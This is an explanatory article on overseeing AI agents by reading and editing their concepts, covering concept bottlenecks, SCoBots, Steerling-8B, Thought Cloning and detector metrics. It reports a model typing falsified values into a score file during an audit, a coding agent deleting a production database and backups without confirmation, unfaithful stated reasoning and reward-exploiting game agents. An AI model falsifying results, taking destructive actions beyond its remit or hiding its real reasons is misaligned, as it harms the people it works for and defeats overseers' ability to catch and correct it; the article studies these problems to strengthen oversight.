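# Human oversight of AI agents by reading and correcting their concepts

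## What overseeing an agent through its concepts means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps, in software, in a game or in the physical world. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent that files travel receipts reads each photograph, picks a category, submits the claim and, if the expense system rejects it, works out what to do next. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a cycle of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting that repeats until the agent finishes or needs a person's input. Agents already refund customers, cancel orders and modify code, and some of their mistakes are costly or impossible to undo.

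Human oversight is the usual safeguard for AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They argue that reviewing outputs alone misses errors, since an agent may silently delete files or make unauthorised payments along the way. The overseer is the person who watches an agent, with or without the help of a monitoring program, and may step in.

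An overseer can watch an agent's actions, measure the numbers inside it, or read the human-understandable concepts it reasons with and correct them when they look wrong. Reading concepts is attractive because the overseer gets a reason in words and can dispute it before the agent acts. But this assumes that the words match what goes on inside the agent, and judging that assumption takes some knowledge of how an agent runs.

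### From input to action

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its input is the user's request together with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history of the session. The network handles this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token.

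The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes these numbers as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, they encode little more than which token is present. At the last layer, multiplying them by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to select the next token. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation.

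The resulting text often includes a chain of thought, in which the model works through the problem before it answers or acts. It can also include a tool call, a structured request to run a command or open a file. The model cannot do either by itself, so surrounding software runs the call and returns the result as new input. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, an agent that has to fix failing tests runs them, reads the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and then reports success. Developers can add code that intercepts, changes or blocks a call before the software runs it.

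A concept is a property or idea that a person can name and assign to part of an agent's reasoning, such as "this folder is a backup" or "this is a test". Activations are not labeled with concepts, so an overseer needs a tool to translate them. The tool's output, which may be scores, words or sentences, is called a readout. One such tool is the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. When applied to an activation, it gives a ranked list of words.

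Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a small example of reading and changing a model's concepts. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the readout partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The steps from web-spinning to spider to eight are an example of concept-level reasoning, which means the route from input to action described as concepts that the system holds, combines and acts on. Swapping the pattern is an intervention, which is any step an overseer takes to change what an agent does next: stopping it, asking it a question, editing a concept or a written thought, or altering its activations.

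Readouts can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns a model's activations into sentences, and warns that these sentences sometimes include made-up details about the text the model was reading. A person can catch those by checking the text, but made-up details about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch.

### Read, judge, intervene, check

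Oversight of a running agent can be described as a four-step loop. The overseer reads what the agent is doing or representing, judges whether it is acceptable for the task, intervenes if it is not, and checks what the agent does afterwards.

The four-step loop resembles an older description of how people supervise automated machinery. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. The loop covers the part of this work done while the agent runs, and it splits monitoring into reading and judging because the two can fail separately. An overseer may have an accurate readout but not know enough to recognize that it shows a problem.

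Checking is the easiest step to forget. When a person refuses a tool call, the refusal stops that command but doesn't change the model's goal. The model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The timing of the loop within a run also matters. A person may approve a plan, confirm one transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the finished work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. But when users have to approve every command, they sometimes tune out the repeated prompts, as Anthropic reports from its own products. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work for irreversible actions. For those, the person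 has to read, judge and intervene before the agent acts.

Baum and colleagues doubt that reviewing each action can work as the main form of control because, they argue, it defeats the autonomy for which people deploy agents. They would shift much of the effort to setting rules before the run, along with conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. Something still has to trigger those conditions while the agent is running, and a concept readout is one candidate.

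### An invented example: the storage bill

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its cloud storage and tells it to cut the monthly bill by a third. The agent lists the folders, finds a very large one that nobody has opened for 90 days, and prepares to delete it. The folder holds the only backups of the customer database. Everything in the table is also invented.

| Where the overseer looks | What appears | What the overseer could do |
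|---|---|---|
| The command | Permanently delete the folder "nightly-archive", 4 terabytes | Block the command, or replace it with a move to cheaper storage |
| The written reasoning | "This is the largest folder and nobody has opened it for 90 days. Deleting it meets the target." | Correct the premise: nobody opens a backup until something breaks |
| A list of active concepts | unused, savings, delete, backup, permanent | Swap the pattern for "unused" for the pattern for "needed" |
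| The raw numbers | 0.83, −1.27, 0.04, 2.11 and thousands more | Stop the run if a trained detector gives a high score, or alter the numbers directly |

The command shows the overseer what the agent is about to do, but not why. The folder's name does not show that these are the only copies, so she has to know that already or look it up. If she blocks the deletion, the agent still has to cut the bill and may try to delete the next-largest folder, which could be another backup.

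She can see from the written reasoning that the agent mistakenly took "unopened" to mean "unneeded". Correcting that premise might protect the other backups too. But the text may leave something out, and Mitchell and colleagues say a known problem of oversight is that an agent's reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

The most telling entry in the concept list is "backup", which the written reasoning never mentions. If the word were missing, the most likely explanation would be that the agent didn't know the folder was a backup. Its presence suggests that the agent has recognized the folder as a backup and is deleting it anyway, which would be grounds for stopping the whole run. Anthropic found a similar discrepancy during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, when "manipulation" appeared in the readout while the model typed falsified values into a score file. But a list of words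 doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Backup" might stand for "this is a backup" or for "there is a backup elsewhere, so deleting is safe", and the two call for opposite responses.

Nobody can read the raw numbers in a model's activations unaided. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, can reduce them to a single score, such as 0.91 for "destructive action". From that score, the overseer learns that something is probably wrong, but not what. She could also steer the model, which means changing its behaviour while it runs by adding to or replacing part of its activations. For instance, she could add a pattern associated with caution. Swapping one concept for another is a form of steering in which the part that changes has a name.

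A similar incident occurred in April 2026 at the software company PocketOS. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem and deleted a storage volume on its own initiative, and the company lost its production database and latest backups. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the outage lasted 30 hours. When asked to explain afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. Because it wrote this after the event, the explanation does not establish what the model was representing during the nine seconds. A person could not have read and judged anything in that time unless the software had first held the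 command back.

### Detecting a problem and correcting it

Detection and correction are easy to confuse in the storage example. Detection means that the overseer can tell, in time, that something is wrong. Correction means that the intervention then leads the agent to do the right thing. A probe score of 0.91 may be enough to detect the deletion without showing the overseer what to change. A standing rule that keeps every deleted folder recoverable for 30 days would repair the damage even if nobody had detected anything.

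*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a test that shows the difference. Small language-model agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, and other models try to rescue runs that go wrong by replacing a single action. The software restores the exact state before that action, executes the replacement and lets the same agent continue. It repeats this five times, then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original, so a rescuing model gets no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

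In one version, the rescuer sees the whole run, knows that it failed, and only has to find a step where a different action would help. In the other, a supervisor watches the run unfold without knowing whether it will fail. The supervisor sees each irreversible action before it executes and may replace one. Some of the runs are successful, and the supervisor loses 5 points for every intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing known failures but was the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower live than after the fact on the same runs. The difference between the two best live supervisors, one of them the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was not statistically significant.

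The live supervisor can act only at certain steps and is penalized for interrupting, so detection may not explain the entire gap. The agents also made honest mistakes and did not try to hide them. Still, the result is a good reason to measure detection, the quality of interventions and recovery separately, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends.

### How to measure detection

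Most detectors, whether they monitor activations, reasoning or actions, score each case and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses *r* for the score and τ for the threshold, which makes the two rates P(*r* ≥ τ | bad) and P(*r* ≥ τ | harmless). Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

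AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every bad case scores higher than every harmless one.

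In another invented example, a detector gives two backup deletions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless clean-ups scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it detects one of the two deletions and raises a false alarm on one of the three clean-ups. With a threshold of 0.35, it detects both deletions and raises the same single false alarm. The AUROC is 0.83 at either threshold, because the deletion scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a deletion and a clean-up.

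A high AUROC can therefore hide poor performance at the threshold someone uses. This matters because harmful cases are usually rare. Among 10 harmful and 1,000 harmless runs, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate raises 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and someone has to deal with all 59. For this reason, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a partial AUROC that counts only the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is at most 20%.

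The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for agents, reports an exploratory experiment in which a new training objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the detection rate from 77.8% to 81.1% at a threshold set for a 10% false-positive limit. The result shows that comparing two monitors by AUROC alone can pick the wrong one for a given alarm limit. It is not grounds for adopting the objective, because the researchers had already seen the test results when they tried it, and a variant for a 5% limit failed badly.

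### Four approaches and where they part

Some researchers build agents whose decisions must pass through a layer of named concepts, called a concept bottleneck, which an overseer can read and edit. Others monitor the chain of thought of agents that think in words. Others decode concepts from the activations of unmodified models, as ranked words or whole sentences. The main alternative to using named concepts is to have a detector score the agent's activations or visible actions.

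Their proponents disagree most deeply about faithfulness, the degree to which a readout or stated reason reflects what caused the behaviour. In the storage example, the word "backup" helps the overseer little if some other part of the network caused the deletion. They also disagree about whether editing a concept changes the agent's conduct or only its next answer, which failures each kind of monitoring catches, whether a person or another program should monitor the agent, and when either should step in.

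## Agents built so that decisions pass through named concepts

Designers can choose a set of concepts first and build a model so that its decisions have to pass through them. This removes much of the doubt an overseer faces when she looks for concepts in a finished model, where the ones she finds may have had nothing to do with its decision. If a model built this way shows "ball above paddle: yes", she is reading one of the numbers it uses to compute its next move. If she changes that number, the model recomputes the move from the new value.

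*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) distinguishes concepts that researchers find in a model after training from concepts that they design beforehand. Found concepts can be unstable. For example, a sparse autoencoder, a popular tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, yields partly different features when retrained from a new random starting point. A designed concept has a name and a place in the computation before training begins, but the designers have to decide in advance which concepts the model will need.

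### How a concept bottleneck works

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back to at least 2009 and credits *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, 2020) with the first systematic study. In a concept bottleneck model, one function, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as an image, and computes a list of concept values *c*. A second function, *f*, computes the output *y* from that list, so *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Since *f* receives only the concept values, the input can affect the output only through them.

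To train both parts, developers need examples with two kinds of label: the correct output and the correct concepts. They then minimise a single number:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures how wrong the outputs are, the concept loss measures how wrong the concept values are, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the number in the "ball above" slot need not have anything to do with the ball, because training will fill the slot with whatever helps the task. A large λ keeps the values close to their labels, even where departing from the labels would improve the outputs. In either case, a value may still carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as concept leakage.

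The overseer can override a concept while the model runs, without retraining the model. She reads the values in *c*, replaces one she knows is wrong, and lets *f* recompute the output.

An invented rule for the video game Pong shows the arithmetic. Two paddles return a ball, one under the agent's control and the other, the enemy, under the game's. Each concept counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. The agent moves up if the score is positive and down if it is negative:

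score for "up" = 1.5 × (ball above) + 2.0 × (enemy above) − 1.0

| Ball | Enemy | Score and move | Without the enemy concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | 2.5, up | 0.5, up |
| Below | Below | −1.0, down | −1.0, down |
| Above | Below | 0.5, up | 0.5, up |
| Below | Above | 1.0, up (wrong) | −1.0, down |

The rule goes wrong only when the ball is below the agent's paddle and the enemy is above it. An overseer who sees this can set "enemy above" to 0 for that one decision, which changes the score from 1.0 to −1.0 and moves the paddle in the correct direction. She can also delete the concept from the rule. The last column shows that the remaining rule gets all four cases right.

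Deletion does not always work this well. Suppose training had given "ball above" a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5. With the enemy concept, the agent would still move correctly whenever the ball and the enemy were on the same side. Without it, the agent's score would never rise above −0.5, so it would never move up. Someone would then have to retrain *f* on the remaining concepts.

### From one decision to a whole game

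An agent in a game learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and adjusts towards those that bring more reward, such as points. The bottleneck carries over if developers swap the task loss for a reinforcement-learning loss, which is low when the agent's actions lead to high reward:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × concept loss

The concept labels then have to come from the environment, which is easy in a simulation because the software tracks where everything is. Delfosse and colleagues cite two earlier groups, led by Niko Grupen and Renos Zabounidis, that put bottlenecks into systems of several agents and kept their performance competitive. Zabounidis and colleagues also added an optional side channel that passes unnamed information to the part that picks the action.

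Delfosse and colleagues left out the side channel in their own agents, which they call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. They also trained the parts separately instead of minimising a joint loss. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames of the game into a list of objects with their properties, including type, current and previous position, size and colour.
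2. A set of functions chosen by a person computes relations from that list, such as the vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, or the point where its path will meet another object.
3. An action selector picks an action from those relations.

The action selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, because networks are easy to train by reinforcement learning. Once the network plays well, an algorithm called VIPER converts it into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In the game Skiing, for example, one branch steers right when the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A person can follow that branch from the positions on the screen to the move.

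This design meets the demand for faithfulness unusually well. The relations are fixed formulas, so if the positions are accurate, a value named "vertical distance between player and ball" contains only that distance. The tree's only inputs are these relations, so each question on the path to an action helped produce that action.

Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots on nine Atari games, with and without guidance. In the guided version, a person removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. For comparison, the researchers also trained conventional deep agents, which process the screen image with a neural network that has no concept layer. They trained each kind of agent three times per game, from different random seeds, for 20 million frames. The table gives the average scores and their spread in two of the games. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus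 the enemy's.

| Player | Pong | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 52 |
| Human | 14.6 | 3,035 |
| Deep agent | 16.4 ± 1.5 | 790 ± 281 |
| SCoBot without guidance | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 2,777 ± 1,332 |
| SCoBot with guidance | 17.5 ± 1.8 | 4,050 ± 218 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots play at least as well as deep agents in all nine games. Their scores mostly support this. In Boxing, however, the guided SCoBot scored 69.0 against the deep agent's 90.3, although the unguided one reached 97.1. The SCoBots' large lead in Kangaroo also depends on the game's configuration. The same kind of deep agent scored 13,297 in an older configuration, more than three times the guided SCoBot's score in the newer one. Delfosse and colleagues ran the SCoBots only in the newer configuration. The experiment shows that agents with a strict bottleneck can play simple games competently, but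 not that the bottleneck is the stronger design.

### The Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

The unguided SCoBot beat the human score in Pong by 2.6 points, so its score gave no sign of a problem. Its decision tree showed that it was choosing its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues found that the enemy paddle in Pong is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions of the ball and the enemy paddle every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between them. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the enemy paddle the more reliable signal. An agent can therefore win by copying the enemy paddle.

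They then hid the enemy paddle while leaving it in play. The unguided SCoBot dropped to about the level of random play, and so did the deep agent, which had evidently learned the same shortcut. Nobody had noticed this before, even though Pong is one of the most familiar test games in the field. Researchers usually explain a deep agent's choice with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that affect it. The maps for Pong highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the enemy, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly. Such a map shows that the enemy matters but not how, whereas the tree contained the actual quantity and the threshold.

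This is the best evidence for building named concepts into agents. The bottleneck helped the researchers form a specific, testable suspicion about the flaw, though it did not prevent it. Their test then found the same flaw in agents without a bottleneck. But the people who spotted the problem had designed the agents and knew how to read the trees, and a single discovery does not show how often an ordinary overseer would notice something similar.

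To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the objects it could use. The guided SCoBot played ordinary Pong as well as before, and it also played well with the enemy hidden. This repair changed the training setup and was not a run-time override. As the test with the hidden paddle showed, an agent that has learned to rely on the enemy has little other information to use when the enemy is hidden. An overseer who found the flaw during a game could have stopped the agent, but she could not have fixed it by switching off one concept.

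In Kangaroo, the problem was the reward, so removing concepts would not have helped. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay there and punch. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, the guided SCoBots completed the level every time. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots collected points without completing it.

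Named concepts make rewards of this kind easy to write, because quantities such as "distance to the next flag" already exist as numbers, but the rewards can still be wrong. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the two flags of the next gate, and it learned to stop between them to collect the reward. They had to add a second reward for speed. With the final rewards, the guided SCoBot scored −6,530, much closer to the human score of −4,336 than the deep agent's −23,004.

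This approach depends on having the right objects. The SCoBots got almost perfect object positions because the extractor read them from the game's memory. When the researchers simulated a worse extractor, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, a version that kept its neural network instead of a tree still learned to play comparably well in every game except Kangaroo. A harder problem is that some games need concepts that are not objects, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and the extractor doesn't supply these. The concepts of an agent that works with files and emails have to come from language, since no memory address records that a folder is the only backup.

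### A concept layer inside a language model

Earlier language models with a concept bottleneck used short lists of concepts for narrow tasks, such as "sport" and "business" for sorting news articles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger bottleneck in Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Steerling-8B writes text by filling in blocks of 64 blank tokens, but the concept layer does not depend on this method, and the team also tested it in smaller models that produce one token at a time.

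Madsen and colleagues argue that explaining a model after training is risky because the training never required an explanation to be valid. A probe may detect a concept in the activations even though the model does not use it. They propose testing whether an explanation can predict, before anyone makes an edit, how the edit will change the output. A concept layer can pass this test exactly if the output is a simple sum of contributions from the concepts.

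To build a list of concepts, the team first had a language model attach about 500 million free-form tags to 44 million short passages. They then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which reduced 14 million distinct tags to a library of 33,732 named concepts. A second model used this library to label the training text.

To check the names, the team showed people lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept. Nine people judged the lists for 100 concepts, rating them clearly recognisable in 55% of responses and incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters scored the fit of machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Because the word lists came from the labelled text and not from Steerling's activations, the study supports the names as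 descriptions of the text but does not test whether the model uses each concept as its name suggests.

The library also reflects what the training text was about more than what an overseer would want to know. About 33,600 of the labels concern subject matter, with science accounting for the largest share. Around 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 cover categories relevant to alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as people intend. The library may have no label for "this action cannot be undone", which an overseer might look for. Shani points out more generally that concepts people impose are easier to interpret, but that fixing them too early may erase distinctions the model would otherwise have learned.

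Madsen and colleagues handle this by letting the model add concepts of its own. Just before Steerling chooses a token, the concept layer splits the activation into three parts:

activation = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Each named concept has a value between 0 and 1, which shows how strongly it is present, and a fixed list of numbers that the model learned for it. The layer multiplies each list by its concept's value and adds up the results. It does the same for about 101,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels and were trained to capture what the named ones miss. The final version of the model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token. The remainder is the part of the activation that neither the named nor the discovered concepts account for.

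Because the matrix multiplication that produces the token scores preserves sums, each score is the sum of one contribution from each concept plus one from the remainder. Suppose that the storage agent from the earlier example ran on such a model and had to choose between the words "delete" and "move". These numbers are invented:

| Source of the contribution | Score for "delete" | Score for "move" |
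|---|---|---|
| Named concept "unused" | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Named concept "backup" | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| All discovered concepts | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Remainder | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The agent would write "delete". If the overseer set "unused" to zero, the totals would become 0.5 and 1.4, and the agent would write "move". She could calculate this by hand before making the change. She could also see that "backup" was already counting against deletion and that "unused" outweighed it, which she could not have learned from a plain list of active concepts. But the edit affects only one token, and the model recomputes its concepts for the next one, so the software would have to keep applying the correction.

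The sum shows how the concepts lead to a word, but not how the many layers before them computed "unused" from the text. It also doesn't record how the concepts relate, so "backup" is as ambiguous as it was in the earlier list of active concepts. SCoBots avoid this ambiguity because their relations name the objects involved, as in the distance between the player and the ball. Shani argues more generally that making concepts explicit does not ensure that they combine by reusable rules.

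The remainder has a more basic problem. It is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts add up exactly however poor the concepts are. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a model could rely mostly on the remainder, which would make the explanation exact but useless. To discourage this, they randomly switch the remainder off during training and train the discovered concepts to account for whatever the named ones leave. They also penalise overlap between the named and discovered parts.

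After the second of three training stages, the concepts supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions and the remainder supplied the other 12.4%. The larger figure includes the discovered concepts, so it does not measure how much of a decision an overseer could read by name. Someone has to study a discovered concept to learn what it stands for, which is the work that designed concepts were meant to avoid. The team tried removing the remainder in small models, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but kept it because the loss of capability was too large. Steerling is thus a much looser bottleneck than the Pong tree, because its discovered concepts have no names until someone works them out and its remainder will never have any.

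### How an overseer edits a concept in Steerling

The simplest edit is to zero one value in the concept layer, but Madsen and colleagues use a more forceful method. To strengthen a concept, the software adds a multiple of the list of numbers the model learned for that concept to the activations in several earlier layers. It chooses each multiple so that the largest direct effect on any single word is the same for every concept.

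To suppress a concept, the software subtracts the list instead and also lowers the scores of only the words that the concept favours. Plain subtraction from all the word scores would raise the score of every word that the concept counts against. When the team tried this with "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

Ordinary steering works similarly, but researchers have to estimate a concept's pattern from a finished model. In Steerling, the pattern is a component the model already uses to choose its words. Even so, after the main training run, some of the rarer concepts stayed inactive however strongly the team pushed them, so the team added short phases that trained the model to respond to such edits.

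This method also loses the exact predictions that the concept layer was meant to allow. Later layers process an addition made in earlier layers before it reaches the concepts, and it can change many of them at once. An overseer can calculate the effect of zeroing "unused" in the last step, but she has to run the model to see the effect of suppressing it several layers earlier.

### What the concept layer costs

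The most direct evidence of how the concept layer affects performance comes from an experiment with smaller models. Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model on the same data, with and without the layer, and measured how quickly the prediction error fell. They trained each type at four levels of computing power, spanning about three orders of magnitude in all. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

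The fitted curves are more favorable to the concept layer than this suggests. In the conventional models, error fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. That would mean models with concepts improve faster, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim this, because the full library of concepts burdens the smallest models. The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only about 4% of Steerling, so the smallest models start from an unusually bad position. The experiment is good evidence against a penalty that grows rapidly with size, but it covered only four levels of computing power and cannot show what happens in much larger models.

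The full Steerling model was compared with other developers' models, not with an identical model without the concept layer. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Steerling was about 10% below their average, although the others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. After instruction training, the gap grew to about a quarter, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effects of less computing power or different training data.

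Steerling can show which concepts contribute to a word, but it is some way from being an agent that a company could trust with its storage account. Before instruction training, it solved 8.5% of the problems on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The team then taught it to follow instructions with a version of a public dataset that leaves out tool use. A developer who wanted Steerling's kind of transparency in a capable agent would have to train a new model from scratch, because the concept layer is part of the original training.

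### When a concept is a whole sentence

*Large Concept Models* (2024), by Loïc Barrault and colleagues, uses "concept" differently, to mean the list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, but a large concept model predicts the numbers for the next sentence, which a separate decoder turns into words. Shani counts this among the designs that compute with explicit concepts, but warns that working with units larger than tokens is not the same as working with human concepts.

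An overseer of such a model could decode and read each predicted sentence before the agent acted on it, much as she could read the reasoning of an agent that writes it out. In principle, she could also replace "Delete the unused folder" with "Move the unused folder to cheaper storage". But no single number in the sentence's representation stands for a named property such as "backup" or "irreversible", so she could not inspect or correct one idea while leaving the rest of the sentence alone.

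## Agents that think in words people can read

When an agent reasons in ordinary language, an overseer can read its reasoning without a predefined library of concepts. Anyone can write "this action cannot be undone", and so can a model that works in sentences. Sentences also show how concepts relate, so "this folder holds the only backup" is less ambiguous than the entry "backup" alone. The overseer can correct the agent's reasoning by writing a better sentence, and she needs no training in decision trees or activations.

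The strongest version of this approach feeds the agent's written thoughts into the part that picks its next action. The approach doesn't help much if those thoughts are only a commentary on decisions the agent makes by other means.

### How Thought Cloning works

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) built an early agent of this kind. Behavioural cloning, the usual way to train an agent by imitation, teaches it to copy what demonstrators do. Hu and Clune also taught their agent to copy what the demonstrators think as they act. Each demonstration contains a mission stated in words and, for every step, what the demonstrator observed, thought and did.

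The agent has two parts. A thought generator receives the mission, the observations so far and the agent's earlier thoughts, and writes a short sentence. An action generator receives the mission, the observations and that sentence, and picks an action. Training minimises the sum of this loss over all steps:

loss = −α log P(demonstrator's thought) − log P(demonstrator's action)

Each P is the probability that the agent assigns to what the demonstrator thought or did, so each term shrinks towards zero as the imitation improves. Hu and Clune set the weight α to 2, so a poor imitation of the thought adds twice as much to the loss as an equally poor imitation of the action. If the agent gives the right thought a probability of 0.5 and the right action 0.8, the loss with natural logarithms is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.61. Raising the thought's probability to 0.8 would cut the loss to 0.67, while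 raising the action's to 1 would only cut it to 1.39.

In addition to the thought, the action generator receives the mission and the observations directly, so it could in principle learn to ignore the thought.

Hu and Clune trained the agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid world of rooms, doors and coloured balls, boxes and keys. In the hardest level, the agent must carry out missions such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key" across nine rooms, some of them behind locked doors. It sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors. A mission can take hundreds of steps.

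Hu and Clune generated the thoughts with fixed rules instead of collecting them from people. The rules translated the internal state of a hand-coded program, which comes with BabyAI and can solve any level, into sentences such as "open red door to explore". This gave them 1 million synthetic trajectories. To imitate the noise in recordings of real people, they added a 1% chance at each step of a random thought with up to six random actions.

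The finished agent solved 96.2% of levels it had not seen, compared with 91.2% for behavioural cloning. A behavioural-cloning agent with about as many parameters and twice as many demonstrations solved 92.7%. An agent with almost the same two-part design, but trained without the thought term in the loss, solved 65.5%. So the agent with readable thoughts performed better than the alternatives, whereas Steerling's concept layer came with slightly lower performance.

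The thoughts also helped the researchers find out why an early version did well in training but often failed in tests. In one run, the agent's thoughts repeated the same mistaken plan, to pick up a blue box, from step 53 until time ran out at step 2,880. During training, the action generator had always received the solver's correct thoughts, so the agent had never practised recovering from a wrong one. When the researchers switched abruptly to the agent's own thoughts, it produced nonsense such as "pickup door door", but a gradual switch worked.

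### Reading, halting and steering the agent

Hu and Clune tested three uses of the thoughts for oversight. Their Future Action Declaration Score is the share of non-movement actions, such as picking up an object or opening a door, that the agent announces in its thoughts beforehand. The score was nearly perfect, even on levels with far longer solutions or more complex missions than were typical in training. An overseer needs this kind of warning to intervene in time. But the score measures only whether the agent's thoughts match its actions, and it would be just as high if some other computation that nobody could read produced both.

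The second use, which Hu and Clune call Precrime Intervention, halts the agent as soon as a forbidden plan appears in its thoughts. They tested three prohibitions, each over five independent runs: touching any red item, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the mission asked for. The last is the hardest to enforce because the agent was trained to do it. In all three tests, halting eliminated almost all of the forbidden behaviour. It required no retraining, so an overseer could decide what to forbid after training, and forbid different things in different places.

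These tests concern preventing forbidden behaviour rather than correcting it. A halted agent does not complete its mission, and in the third test no agent could complete it without breaking the prohibition. Hu and Clune report how many episodes contained the forbidden behaviour, but not how often the method halted harmless episodes (its false-positive rate).

To test the third use, steering, the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's and did not change the action generator. The agent then performed almost perfectly, even on the hardest levels, where it had done much worse with its own thoughts. This is the best evidence in the study that the thoughts influence the actions, because only the thoughts had changed. It also shows that most of the agent's failures came from its planning. However, the solver supplied a correct thought at every step. An overseer who rewrites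 one thought helps much less, since the thought generator writes a new one at the next step and may return to the old plan.

### What scripted thoughts leave out

The near-perfect declaration score is largely due to the scripted training data. Except in the small share of random segments, the thought names the solver's current goal and the solver then pursues it, and the agent learned to reproduce that pattern. People who talk while they play a game leave things out, change their minds without saying so and invent reasons afterwards. Hu and Clune hope to train future agents on online videos with transcripts, and expect that filters can remove remarks such as "please subscribe to my channel". They acknowledge that such agents could also learn false but persuasive rationalisations from people, and that the method is not a complete safety solution.

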